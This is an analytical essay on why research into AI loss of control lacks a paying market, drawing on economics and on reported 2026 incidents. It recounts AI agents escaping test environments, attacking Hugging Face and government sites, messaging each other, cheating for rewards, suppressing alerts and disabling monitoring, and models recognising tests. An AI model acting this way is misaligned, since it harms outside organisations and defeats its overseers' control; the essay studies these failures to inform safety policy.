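# Why AI loss-of-control research has no paying market

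## Loss-of-control research and what a market for it would need

Loss-of-control research is technical work whose main purpose is to prevent, detect or contain situations in which AI systems act outside anyone's control. Universities, charities, government institutes and frontier developers (the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models) all do some of it. A recurring argument in AI policy, based as much on ordinary economics as on computer science, holds that no market will pay properly for this work. This is because the people it protects cannot see what they would be buying, would be protected even if somebody else paid, and would not survive the worst failures to complain about them.

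### What counts as loss of control

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines loss of control as scenarios in which one or more general-purpose AI systems "operate outside of anyone's control" and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. It concentrates on active loss of control, in which a system disables monitoring, conceals what it does or resists shutdown. In passive loss of control, people hand so many decisions to AI that they lose control without any system resisting. Active loss of control requires a system that is able to undermine control, tends to use that ability, and is deployed where it has the opportunity.

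Experts disagree widely about how likely loss of control is. Some think it implausible, while others count human extinction among the possible outcomes. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that current systems showed early signs of the relevant abilities, but not at the level loss of control would require. Casper and Mindermann (2026) agreed with that judgement in July in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, but noted that behaviour that undermines control had become a major obstacle to safety testing in practice.

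Other definitions are broader. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI defines loss of control as humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) point out that loss of control arguably already happens under this definition, citing a coding system that wiped an entire production database after being explicitly told to change nothing. They read the 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report as excluding such a case because control was easy to regain.

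Stix and colleagues divide loss of control into three degrees. A "deviation" causes at most about $1.4 billion in harm, a threshold adapted from a United States homeland-security risk assessment, and people can contain it fairly easily. "Bounded" loss of control causes great damage, but people can still contain it, perhaps at great cost. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and causes the most severe harm possible, such as human extinction. They reviewed 130 works and found only 12 scenarios concrete enough to estimate the damage in dollars. The lowest estimate was about $30 billion, and four scenarios ended in extinction.

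The severity of a loss-of-control failure matters a great deal for a market. If an AI system wipes a customer's database, the customer can complain and the supplier will listen. This is a precursor incident, a small, survivable event in which an AI system acts outside its authorised limits. A terminal failure is so large that the developer, or the society it sells to, does not survive to respond. The argument that loss-of-control research has no paying market is mainly about terminal failures, and much of the dispute over it is about how well precursor incidents warn of them.

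Chin (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, argues that the concept has weak foundations because people who write about losing control rarely define control first. Chin ties control to the "setting and getting of goals" and concludes that people can lose some of it to AI far below superhuman level, and that this has long been possible. Chin may well be right about what the word means, but a definition this wide includes many everyday failures that customers notice and will pay to avoid, so the market argument needs the narrow definition.

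### The research and its two neighbours

Researchers working on prevention start by asking how a model comes to pursue goals nobody intended. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. One remedy is to make training more varied. Other researchers aim to build systems that only predict, which could then serve as safeguards on systems that act.

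Detection includes interpretability (the study of a model's internal components), monitoring of the reasoning text that many models produce before they answer, and tests for dangerous abilities. The tests have become harder to trust because models can recognize that they are being tested (evaluation awareness) and may then behave differently.

Containment researchers plan for the possibility that prevention has failed. They design monitors, restrict what a system can access, and use some AI systems to oversee others, so that a model with bad aims can do little to achieve them. They also write safety cases, which are structured arguments that a given model is unlikely to get around its safeguards.

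Loss-of-control research differs from work on reliability and misuse. Bengio and colleagues' list of known failures includes a case where a model cited a nonexistent discount for bereaved passengers. A common remedy is to have the model look up the real policy in a database before it answers. An airline has an obvious reason to pay for that, since the mistake loses it money and embarrasses it. Misuse safeguards address danger from the person asking. For example, a developer might train a model to refuse questions about pathogenic viruses. A model that answered them would be doing just what its user wanted. In an active loss of control, the system itself works against the people who are supposed to run it.

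Some safety work also makes AI products more useful or easier to sell. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) note in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* that reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, began as a safety technique and also made models more helpful. In *Safeguarding the safeguards*, Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023) treat alignment work, which makes AI systems act as their developers intend, as important for both commerce and safety. Partly for that reason, they suggest that governments and similar funders pick out the alignment work that reduces accidents or misuse. Casper and Mindermann call worries about reliability and security leading bottlenecks to the adoption of AI agents, systems that act with little human oversight. Confining an agent to a closed test environment, or monitoring it live and being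 ready to shut it down, helps to sell agents and to keep them under control. Companies therefore produce some protection against loss of control as a by-product of making things people want to buy, which leaves open the question of how to get the rest.

### What a paying market needs

A paying market needs a buyer who benefits from the good and can recognise it when he sees it, and a seller who can withhold it if he does not pay. A raincoat meets these conditions because it keeps the buyer dry, he finds out in the first shower whether it works, and the shop keeps it until he pays. The buyer's willingness to pay, the most he would give up for the good, must also exceed the cost of supplying it. Economists have a name for the problem that arises when each condition fails.

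An **externality** is a cost or benefit of a transaction that falls on people who are not party to it. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) uses the example of a 2018 recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagens over a brake fault. Bad brakes endanger pedestrians as well as the driver who chose the car. Pedestrians have no say in what the driver spends on brakes, so the amount the driver is willing to pay reflects pedestrians' safety only if conscience or the law makes the driver take it into account.

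A **credence good** is a good whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after using it. For example, a mechanic tells a driver that his gearbox needs replacing. The driver pays and the car runs, but he never learns whether the old gearbox would have run just as well. A bad restaurant loses its regulars within weeks because they can judge the food, but a garage may lose no business by replacing a gearbox unnecessarily.

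A **public good** is a good that people cannot be kept from enjoying and that one person's use does not diminish. A flood barrier, for example, protects every house behind it, including any whose owner refused to contribute, and protecting one house leaves no less protection for the others. Each owner does best if the others pay, so the barrier may never be built, even though every owner would gladly pay a share to have it.

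A developer can charge for only some of the benefits of loss-of-control research. It can keep a technique secret and sell access to the model that the technique improved, refusing anyone who does not pay. But it cannot limit the benefit of avoiding a catastrophe to those who pay.

### The argument

Set out in steps, the argument runs:

1. **No customer feedback.** The failures that matter most are terminal. They leave no customers to complain, sue or change supplier, so a developer never learns from its sales that it spent too little.
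2. **No verification in advance.** Before such a failure, buyers cannot check whether the protection they would be paying for works.
3. **Harm that falls on everyone.** The harm reaches people whether or not they bought protection, and the protection reaches them whether or not they paid.

*Conclusion:* loss-of-control research has no paying market.

The lack of feedback and the lack of verification are both problems of information, and they block a market only together. If buyers could test the protection beforehand, they would not need to learn from disasters, and if disasters were small and frequent, they could learn from those. Premise 3 is an obstacle on its own. A buyer who knew exactly which developer was safest would still have reason to let others pay the premium, because his own purchase barely changes the risk he lives under. Refuting the argument therefore requires refuting premise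 3 and at least one of the two premises about information.

How much the premises prove depends on what "no paying market" means. The **strong thesis** is that nobody has a private reason to pay for the research. The **weak thesis** is that some do, but they pay far less than the research is worth to society, and mostly for its visible parts.

Let V be the value to society of the next dollar of research, and s the share of that value that returns to whoever spends the dollar. Society gains whenever V is above 1, but a payer who considers only its own return stops when s × V falls to 1. If a developer recovers 5 per cent of the benefit, it will fund only projects worth at least 20 times their cost and leave undone those worth between 1 and 20 times. Having ten such developers does not solve this, because each still decides based on its own 5 per cent rather than their combined share, and would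 prefer that one of the other nine pay.

The strong thesis is that s is zero for everybody, which none of the three premises implies. Premise 3 makes s small, and the other two make it hard for a payer to know what s is. The phrase "visible parts" is needed because s varies from project to project. A safety test with a publishable score can impress a customer or satisfy a regulator, whereas years of work on whether a model hides its aims may end in a result that no outsider can assess. Delaney and colleagues list reputation, regulation and usefulness as companies' incentives for safety research, and expect all three to be weak for some kinds of work.

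The visible parts also matter to donors. *Assessing the impact of safety work needs equilibrium*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a model in which visible warning signs prompt people to spend on safety. If donors fund work that removes those signs, their money may only replace spending that would have happened anyway. Funding ambitious alignment research avoids this problem because it leaves the signs in place. This argument assumes something like the weak thesis, since under the strong thesis there would be no private spending to replace.

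### The usual incentives, only weaker

Askell and two colleagues, all then at OpenAI, argued for an early version of the weak thesis in 2019. They wrote that companies in most industries have three kinds of incentive to make products safe. Customers who can tell which products are unsafe pay less for them or refuse them, liability law makes companies pay for the harm they do, and regulators set and enforce rules. AI companies have the same incentives, they wrote, but these "appear to be weaker than they are in other industries".

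Their reasons include early forms of all three premises. Buyers cannot judge the safety of a complex model any more than airline passengers can judge aviation software, and waiting to see what goes wrong is a poor plan if the harm may be irreversible. Harm from AI often falls on third parties, including future generations, who cannot penalise a company today. Their point about feedback is conditional on progress coming in a sudden leap. The value of a system that put its owner years ahead would then be "largely divorced from the process of getting market feedback", and courts could hold the owner liable only for accidents short of catastrophe.

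Two further reasons fall outside the three premises. Developers may not know how risky their systems are, so even a well-meaning one can spend too little on safety. Competition makes this worse where being first is an advantage. A company that cuts safety work to move faster gives its rivals a reason to do the same, until all of them are running greater risks than they would like and their relative positions have barely changed. Askell and colleagues ask why drug companies do not race to the bottom like this. They think the most plausible answer is that law, regulation and the market already make established industries bear more of the cost of their failures.

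This analysis should be applied to loss-of-control research with some caution. They wrote about responsible AI development in general, which covers biased sentencing software and facial recognition as well as catastrophe. They assumed that companies seek only profit in order to study a bad case, and said they did not find that assumption plausible. They also granted that being first may not be profitable, in which case companies would have much less reason to race.

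A recent formal model offers some support for this. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) models a company that supplies a language model to several firms selling competing products built on it. Competition generally pushes those firms to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit, but the supplier may invest too little because it is not fully compensated for the surplus its safety work creates. Tsoy is concerned with toxicity, malicious use and misinformation, which are harms that people can survive and notice. If a supplier can underinvest in preventing these, it would probably underinvest in preventing loss of control too, though the formal model does not show this.

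Actual spending is also hard to reconcile with the strong thesis. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work? (2025)* cites OpenAI's decision to disband its "superalignment" team, the only one it had dedicated to the technical problem of controlling future superhuman systems, as a sign that AI firms neglect catastrophic risk in particular. But OpenAI had set up and paid for the team, so it had some reason to fund this work, even though that reason did not last.

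### What the replies have to show

Three common replies to the argument are that founders want to survive, that investors demand safety, and that a reputation for safety attracts talent and wins over governments. Each points to somebody with a private reason to pay, so each first challenges the strong thesis, a claim about everybody that one real exception would refute. Askell and colleagues partly anticipated the founders' reply when they noted in a footnote that a disaster that also harms the company or its customers is not wholly external to the company, though the company may still give it too little weight.

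The weak thesis is harder to refute because it already includes the claim that such people exist. A reply has to show how much money they would provide and that it would reach work outsiders can't see. A founder's fear for his own life is a real motive, but his is only one of about eight billion lives at stake. Investors can act only on risks they can price. Reputation depends on what outsiders can observe, so even a large budget justified by reputation would tend to go to published tests before research on whether a model behaves the same when nobody is testing it.

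## Why the worst failures give developers no customer feedback

### How a company comes to fix an ordinary defect

Suppose several travel agencies put chatbots on their websites, an example Tsoy uses, and one chatbot gives a customer bad advice about cancelling her booking. She loses her deposit and complains. The agency can refund her, or refuse and lose her business next year. Either way, it loses money and can trace the loss to the chatbot. The agency then pays to have the chatbot retrained, or presses the underlying model's supplier to retrain it, and the next version gives better advice.

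Customer feedback can work even if nobody foresees the mistake or cares about the customer. But the customer has to notice her loss, know whom to blame, and be able to refuse to buy again.

Tsoy's model, with one provider and m competing firms, puts the story into equations. The firms bear the whole cost of accidents and the provider bears none directly, because it is hard to hold the provider responsible for what a chatbot does after another company has trained and deployed it. Their profits are:

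provider's profit = access fees − running costs − provider's safety spending

firm's profit = sales − production costs − accident costs − access fee − firm's safety spending

The provider moves first and decides how much safety training to do. It then bargains with each firm over the access fee, each firm decides how much safety training to add, and the firms compete for customers. Training reduces accidents, but each extra data point helps less than the one before. A firm's cost per unit sold is

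c = a + b / (k + n^ρ)^β

Here k is the firm's own safety training and n is the provider's, both counted in data points. The cost with a perfectly trained model is a, the penalty for accidents is b, and β sets how quickly accidents fall as training grows. The factor ρ, between 0 and 1, discounts the provider's training because general data fits a travel agency's problems less well than the agency's own data does.

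A firm adds training until the next data point costs more than it saves, which happens when the total reaches

k_m = (β × b × A / λ)^(1/(1+β))

where λ is the price of a data point and A is how sharply the firm's profit falls when its unit cost rises. The firm buys whatever part of k_m the provider has not already supplied. If β and λ are both 1 and b × A is 100, for example, k_m is 10, and a firm whose provider has supplied the equivalent of 4 will add 6. If customers become less forgiving and b doubles, k_m rises to about 14. If accidents cost the firm nothing, b is zero and so is k_m.

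The provider has no accident costs of its own, but a safer model saves the firms money, so it can charge them more. How much more depends on its bargaining power φ, which also lies between 0 and 1. If the firms pay by subscription and still do some training themselves, the provider's training settles at

n = (m × φ × ρ × λ / λ_p)^(1/(1−ρ))

where λ_p is the provider's price per data point. The amount that would maximise the whole industry's profit is the same expression without φ. If φ and ρ are both one half, the provider stops at a quarter of that amount. The firms would gladly club together to pay for more, but each bargains separately, so the money never reaches the provider.

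Competition generally pushes the firms' own spending above the level that would be best for the industry, because a firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes sales from its rivals. The firm counts those sales as a gain, but for the industry they are partly a transfer. More competition does not always produce more safety, however. It also reduces profits, and in Tsoy's model it can reduce the total amount of training.

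### Where the chain breaks

Tsoy states that the analysis "does not account for catastrophic risks posed by the models", and adding them would be difficult. In Tsoy's economic model, accidents rise in proportion to use, so a busy firm has many of them and can calculate their cost from its own accounts. All safety spending by the firms and the provider depends on b, a cost that the firms pay while they continue selling. After a terminal failure, a developer has no later sales to lose, no complaints to answer and no next version to improve.

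A terminal failure would wipe out all of a developer's future profits, so the developer might pay a good deal to reduce the chance of one. But it can't learn how large that chance is from its customers. A careful developer with a 1 per cent risk of terminal failure each year would have a 95 per cent chance of getting through five years without one, and a careless developer with a 10 per cent risk would have a 59 per cent chance. Five clean years are therefore only weak evidence of care. Until a disaster happens, the careless developer saves money and its customers are just as happy.

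### Seven weeks of warnings at OpenAI

One objection is that a system able to escape human control permanently would probably escape briefly and clumsily first, and developers could learn from these earlier incidents. The events of 2026 allow a rough test of this.

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their isolated environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, an online platform for AI models and datasets. The test, called ExploitGym, required agents to exploit software flaws and retrieve a hidden answer. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), it had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and agents stuck on those 198 looked for solutions elsewhere. METR, which evaluates AI models, estimated that about 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages and about 700 took part in the attack, as Exame's *CEO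 da Hugging Face diz que risco existencial da IA* (2026) reports.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes warning signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. On 12 May an agent left a note for other agents in Artifactory, a service that stores software packages for the test environments. Two weeks later an agent used the same service to reach the internet. An internal team noticed both kinds of behaviour in late May, but the people who later had to respond did not know how significant the messages were. On 26 June agents gained administrator access to the service, and on 4 July their heavy traffic brought it down.

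The day after the outage, the security team opened an incident, blocked a known route to higher privileges and rebuilt the service, which happened to wipe the agents' messages. OpenAI then resumed testing, and by 8 July the agents had a new message board. This is roughly how a company handles an ordinary defect, by restoring something people need. The agents' ability to get round their limits was more alarming, but it had not inconvenienced anyone enough to get the same attention.

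OpenAI also had better safeguards than the ones it was using. Its software for monitoring models' written reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach, but OpenAI was not running it on these tests. The company later found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure in ExploitGym could fall more than 100-fold when it added the instructions and surrounding software of the commercial ChatGPT. The protection was strongest where there were customers. OpenAI says it tests with fewer safeguards to find out what a model can do. That reasonably explains the missing restrictions, but it is less convincing for the missing monitors, which could have run without interfering with the tests.

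### How developers found out

Anthropic had similar trouble. In July it disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). It found the cases by scanning 141,000 transcripts. According to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought*, the scan relied on an AI agent and missed a fourth case, which Anthropic came across in August while collecting transcripts to share with METR.

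Delays like this were common. The dates below come from ITPro, OpenAI, Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*, and *OpenAI Agent Review Costs Over $500K a Day* (2026) by Bot Mutiny, a small site that relays reporting by the Guardian.

| Incident | When it happened | When the developer found it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 has unintended internet access in a hacking exercise | January | August |
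| OpenAI agent enters an Australian Medicare statistics portal | 18 June | 11 August |
| OpenAI agents enter a New South Wales government website | June | 29 September |
| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face | July | 19–20 July |
| OpenAI agent escapes a training environment and reaches an outside chatbot | 20 September | About 15 minutes later |

Most of these discoveries came from developers' own monitoring or their searches of old records. Accounts conflict on how OpenAI learned of the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI credits an internal security alert on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed the intrusion. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in a lawsuit against OpenAI in November, states that by OpenAI's own account, the company learned of its loss of control from Hugging Face. Neither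 account attributes the discovery to a complaint from a dissatisfied user of OpenAI's products.

### Who was harmed and who reacted

Most of the victims were outsiders. Hugging Face said the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets whose names suggested a link to the tests, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. InfoCity's *OpenAI приостановила обучение новых ИИ-моделей* (2026) describes an OpenAI agent that found access keys on a US Department of Education website and tried to use them to get into its databases. Other agents scanned data from a UN trade body more than 16,000 times. ITPro, citing Reuters, reports that agents left messages for one another on a high-school teacher's chemistry site and on the personal websites of Polish technology workers. By early October OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations,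 according to Reuters' *OpenAI alerts more than 100 groups about rogue AI agent activity*.

The July events did little harm to OpenAI's own customers. The company says the events did not affect customer data or how its products worked. InfoCity reports one exception from a later review, which found that agents had published 53 images belonging to ChatGPT users.

A Polish programmer who finds machine-written messages on his website can complain, but he may have no OpenAI subscription to cancel. Customer feedback was already weak for these small incidents because most of the people harmed were not the customers whose money OpenAI depends on. In a terminal failure, there would be no feedback because no customers would survive to give it.

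They had to apply pressure in other ways. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI for details of the attack and $100 million worth of computing resources to build cyber defences, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for 'radical transparency' in wake of OpenAI attack*. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reports that other AI executives also wanted to know how the attack had happened. Australia's prime minister announced the Medicare breach himself.

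California sued OpenAI on 16 November. Its attorney general called the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable" (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026), and his complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK notes that OpenAI had publicly reported 27 such incidents by then, that a loss of control is not necessarily a successful attack, and that no court has tested the allegations. The state wants a judge to make OpenAI change how it works and give up profits from the practices at issue. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026).

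According to the same report, at least eight states have filed separate suits contending that ChatGPT harms children and gives adults dangerous medical advice. The people harmed in those cases are ChatGPT users, so they or their families can report the harm, and OpenAI can see which conversations went wrong.

### What OpenAI spent, and whether customers left

OpenAI made substantial changes despite little pressure from customers. It reports that it paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, on its latest models intended for release. It also moved staff to security and alignment, devoted much more computing power to monitoring, and held back its largest planned training run. It describes the cost and delay to its research as significant but gives no total. Some of this would probably have happened anyway, because OpenAI was also preparing for the abilities of its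 next flagship model, GPT-6 Astra.

In September it again paused training of its most advanced models. Mediafax attributes the pause to the escape on 20 September, while InfoCity links it to agents' behaviour on government and other outside websites.

OpenAI is searching about 50 petabytes of records for unintended agent activity, and Bot Mutiny reports that this costs more than $500,000 a day. That is around 0.4 per cent of revenue if OpenAI takes in $50 billion a year, or about 0.3 per cent if it takes in $70 billion. The Paypers cites an October Reuters account in which OpenAI told investors that annualised revenue had reached $50 billion and would rise to $70 billion by the end of the year. But Axios, in *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (September 2026), had already put it close to $70 billion, though it may have picked up the year-end projection. The pauses and the extra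 monitoring, for which there is no figure, may well have cost far more than the search.

Neither revenue figure suggests that customers left in large numbers. OpenAI told investors that growth had accelerated after it launched GPT-6 Astra in September, less than two months after the attack became public. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because total revenue can rise while some customers leave, a better model attracts buyers whatever they think of the company's safety, and OpenAI had also cut the prices of its cheaper models. Still, if customers left or spent less because of what OpenAI's agents did in July, the loss was too small to stop the company growing.

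The incidents therefore count against the strong thesis that nobody has a private reason to pay. OpenAI spent significant money after failures that seem to have driven away few customers. Its motives probably included fear of regulators and lawsuits, concern for its reputation, and a sincere wish to keep control of its systems, but its public statements don't show how much each one mattered.

### Warning signs as a thermostat

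*Assessing the impact of safety work needs equilibrium*, a post from September 2026, bases its argument about warning signs and donors on a general account of this kind of response, which starts from a rule for a company's budget. A company funds safety work until the last dollar spent on it brings the same commercial benefit as the last dollar spent on making its models more capable. This is a harder test than breaking even. If a dollar of capability work earns three dollars, a dollar of safety work has to earn three as well. A developer that recovers 5 per cent of the benefit would then fund only projects worth at least 60 times their cost, rather than the 20 times needed to break even.

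Incidents make safety work more commercially valuable. The post's author thinks that OpenAI's safety effort had fallen behind what its increasingly capable models required, that this led to the Hugging Face attack, and that companies now have much stronger commercial reasons to invest in safety. Over the longer term, warning signs prompt safety effort, which reduces the warning signs, so people relax and effort falls again. Effort settles at a level that matches the danger people can see, which may be much smaller than the danger they are in.

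The thermostat also stops working at the worst moment. The post divides the future into three phases:

- In the first, AI systems could not take over even if nobody restrained them.
- In the second, they could take over if developers did not restrain them, but the restraints hold.
- In the third, they can take over despite the restraints.

Poor safety produces visible incidents in the first phase and mostly incidents that companies catch internally in the second. In the third phase it produces a takeover, after which nobody can improve safety in response.

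The author concludes from this that if large warning signs are what lead governments to act, safety work that prevents them during the first phase may do slight harm. Developers would ideally hold back some techniques for restraining AI systems until the second phase begins, but it is hard to know when that is. The author acknowledges great uncertainty about whether AI systems could take over, and a developer that waited too long would not get a second chance. The extra warning signs would also harm people such as the users whose images ended up online.

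The thermostat analogy describes 2026 reasonably well, although the post does not measure how much companies spent before and after the attack. Slow discovery of incidents is a bigger problem for the analogy. OpenAI took almost eight weeks to find the intrusion into the Medicare portal, and Anthropic took about seven months to find its fourth case. If AI systems were improving quickly, people could be responding to the failures of one generation of models while the next was already in training.

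### Whether fixing small failures prevents large ones

Some of what OpenAI learned should help against worse failures too. It traced the July attack to four behaviours: cheating to get rewards, persisting with tasks that seemed impossible, communicating without permission, and adopting goals from other agents. A takeover by AI systems could plausibly involve any of these. OpenAI is now training models to stop safely when a task is broken and to distrust unauthorised instructions, and it hopes to develop techniques that work against failures it has not yet seen.

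The escape on 20 September was an early test of the new arrangements. An agent in training was trying to identify the author of a blog post and reached a public chatbot through DNS, the system that translates website names into network addresses. Mediafax reports that monitoring detected this in about 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. In July, detection had taken more than a week. But the run continued for about two and a half hours. In August, OpenAI had set a rule that, for the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity if they could not establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. Reviewers had also misread some earlier alerts, assuming that an agent had not escaped because it failed to get the information it was seeking.

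OpenAI then put two independent blocks on the DNS route, either of which should be enough to close it. It was clearly learning from its mistakes, but only about one route at a time, after an agent had used it. That is acceptable only as long as every escape is survivable.

Relying on visible failures is also a problem because a system able to take over might not leave a record of what it did. Investigators could reconstruct the July attack partly because the agents wrote down what they were doing. One noted in its reasoning that it was using a leaked credential against an outside company and that this was probably unauthorised. OpenAI has since used hindsight about this kind of behaviour to improve its monitors. But if a developer fixes 90 per cent of the failures it can see and none of those it can't, its reported incidents will fall by 90 per cent even if the risk of a terminal failure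 hasn't changed. The equilibrium post describes a worse possibility, in which companies cover up problems in ways that make their AI systems deceptive. OpenAI itself reported in October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press's account of California's complaint.

People can also draw opposite lessons from the same incident. Delangue, whose company was attacked in July, said in November that the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI was close to zero. Exame points out that this is his personal estimate, and that measuring failures like the July attack helps people build protections but does not give a rate for future catastrophes.

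Problems that decision-makers can understand give more reason for optimism. *Legible vs Illegible AI Safety Problems* suggests that company leaders and governments are unlikely to allow the release of an AI system while such a problem remains unsolved. One reader of the post was not comfortable relying on this, because people with strong enough incentives might go ahead anyway. OpenAI did hold back in at least one case. In September, it shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). OpenAI gave up or postponed the sales because of its own tests, before any customer could complain. Tests can replace customer feedback in this way only for failures that a model shows during testing.

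## Why buyers cannot verify the safety they would be paying for

### When a buyer can judge what he has bought

A developer that tests its models well can catch some failures before release, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra. A market can reward this only if buyers can tell that developer from one that tests badly. Whether they can do so depends on the kind of good they are buying.

Customers can judge some goods before paying, such as a coat by its colour. They can judge others, such as tinned tuna, only by trying them, but one bad tin is enough to make a customer change brands. Economists call the first kind search goods and the second experience goods, a distinction Phillip Nelson drew in 1970. In 1973, Michael Darby and Edi Karni added credence goods, which buyers have to take on trust, such as a gearbox replacement.

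A company choosing an AI model can look up the price before it signs, and it will know within weeks how well the model writes code. But protection against loss of control is a credence good, meaning that buyers cannot judge its quality even after using it. If the model never tries to escape, the company cannot tell whether safety research prevented an attempt or whether the model would never have tried anyway.

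AI developers do not fully know how safe their own systems are. Bengio and colleagues write that mature safety-critical industries often have to meet numerical reliability thresholds, while computer scientists cannot yet give robust, quantifiable assurances that an AI system will avoid a particular harmful behaviour. Developers still know much more than their customers, including which safety problems came up during development and how a model did on internal tests. They also have internal systems more capable than the ones they sell. If developers published all of this information, buyers would be better informed but would still face the same uncertainty as the developers.

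The number of precursor incidents a developer reports is a poor guide to its safety, because it depends on how hard the developer looks for them. Suppose a careful developer's models misbehave 10 times a year and it detects nine cases, while a careless developer's models misbehave 30 times and it detects six. A buyer who compared the published counts would choose the careless developer.

### A market in which careful sellers lose money

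George Akerlof showed in 1970 what can happen when sellers know the quality of their goods and buyers do not. His example was used cars, but the reasoning also applies to AI models. Suppose care costs a developer 10 more per unit, and a buyer would pay 15 more for a model with proof that its developer was careful. With proof, they can share a gain of 5.

Now suppose half the developers are careful, but buyers have no proof of which ones. A buyer will then offer only half of 15, or 7.5 extra. A careful developer spends 10 to earn that 7.5. It loses 2.5 on every unit, so it stops taking care or stops selling. Buyers come to expect less care and offer less for it, until the extra payment falls to zero.

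| Share of sellers who are careful | Extra price buyers offer | Careful seller's gain per unit |
|---|---|---|
| All | 15 | 5 |
| Two-thirds | 10 | 0 |
| Half | 7.5 | −2.5 |
| None | 0 | −10 |

Careful sellers make money when they are more than two-thirds of the market, but even then the market isn't stable. A careless seller gets the same price without spending the 10 on care, so whatever the share of careful sellers, each of them would earn 10 more per unit by quietly dropping its care. The owner of a used car can do little to change its quality, whereas an AI developer decides how much care to take with each new model.

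This example leaves out that care may save a developer losses of its own, and that some developers take care because they think it right. The buyer's 15 is probably too high, since much of the protection goes to other people. Developers that talk about safety have also stayed in the market, so a more realistic prediction is that they keep selling but spend less on the care that nobody can see.

### How many tests it would take

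The obvious remedy is to test the model and publish the results. Suppose a developer wants to claim that its model tries to escape in fewer than one in a million uses. If the true failure rate is p, the chance that the model gets through n independent trials without failing is (1 − p)^n. To make the claim with 95 per cent confidence, the developer needs enough trials that a model failing one time in a million would have at most a 5 per cent chance of passing them all:

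(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

Showing with 95% confidence that a model fails in fewer than one in a million trials takes about three million trials without a failure. If the model fails once during testing, the total rises to about 4.7 million.

Smaller tests support much weaker claims. ExploitGym, the hacking test that led to the Hugging Face attack, had 898 tasks. If a model completed 898 independent trials without misbehaving, its developer could claim a failure rate below about one in 300. If customers ran the model ten million times a day, that could still allow more than 30,000 failures a day. Even a rate of one in a million would allow ten failures a day, which may be acceptable for precursor incidents but not for terminal failures.

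A large company can afford to run three million short exchanges with a chatbot. Long tasks are harder to test. If each trial takes an hour and the developer runs 1,000 at once, three million trials take 125 days, and by then the developer may have a newer model to sell.

The formula also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. In July's test, hundreds of agents exchanged messages and took up one another's goals, so counting each agent as a separate trial would greatly overstate the evidence. Tests can also miss problems that appear in real use. Bengio and colleagues describe a study in which language models trained to sound warm were 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice. These models scored about as well on standard tests as more reliable models, so a buyer relying on the scores would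 have missed the difference.

### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness makes this worse. Suppose a model misbehaves only when it believes nobody is testing it, and it recognises nine tests out of ten. Only a tenth of the trials can reveal the misbehaviour, so the developer needs 30 million trials instead of three million. If the model recognises every test, no number of trials is enough.

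*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i et al., 2026) measured how well 12 models can tell tests from real use. The study collected 746 records of AI systems at work, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use, and asked each model which was which. Because models respond differently to different wordings, the study used up to five questions for each model, chosen from a list of 20 to best bring out its ability. A record's score was the share of questions to which the model answered "evaluation".

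Each model's result is an AUROC, roughly the chance that a randomly chosen test gets a higher score than a randomly chosen piece of real use, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The models' AUROCs ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, with Claude Opus 4.6 the highest. The newest model did best within each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families.

These numbers measure an ability that models showed when researchers asked for it. They do not show how often a model wonders during a task if it is being tested, or whether it would then act differently. The measurement is also biased, because models tended to judge real conversations as more realistic when a Claude model had taken part in them. The identity of the model in the conversation explained about 11 per cent of the variation in scores. Li and colleagues could only partly correct for this because some of their groups of records were small.

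A buyer cannot correct for evaluation awareness just by treating every good result as inflated. A model that recognises a test may behave well because it is being watched or, as Li and colleagues point out, badly because it thinks a simulation has no real consequences. It may also deliberately underperform to hide an ability.

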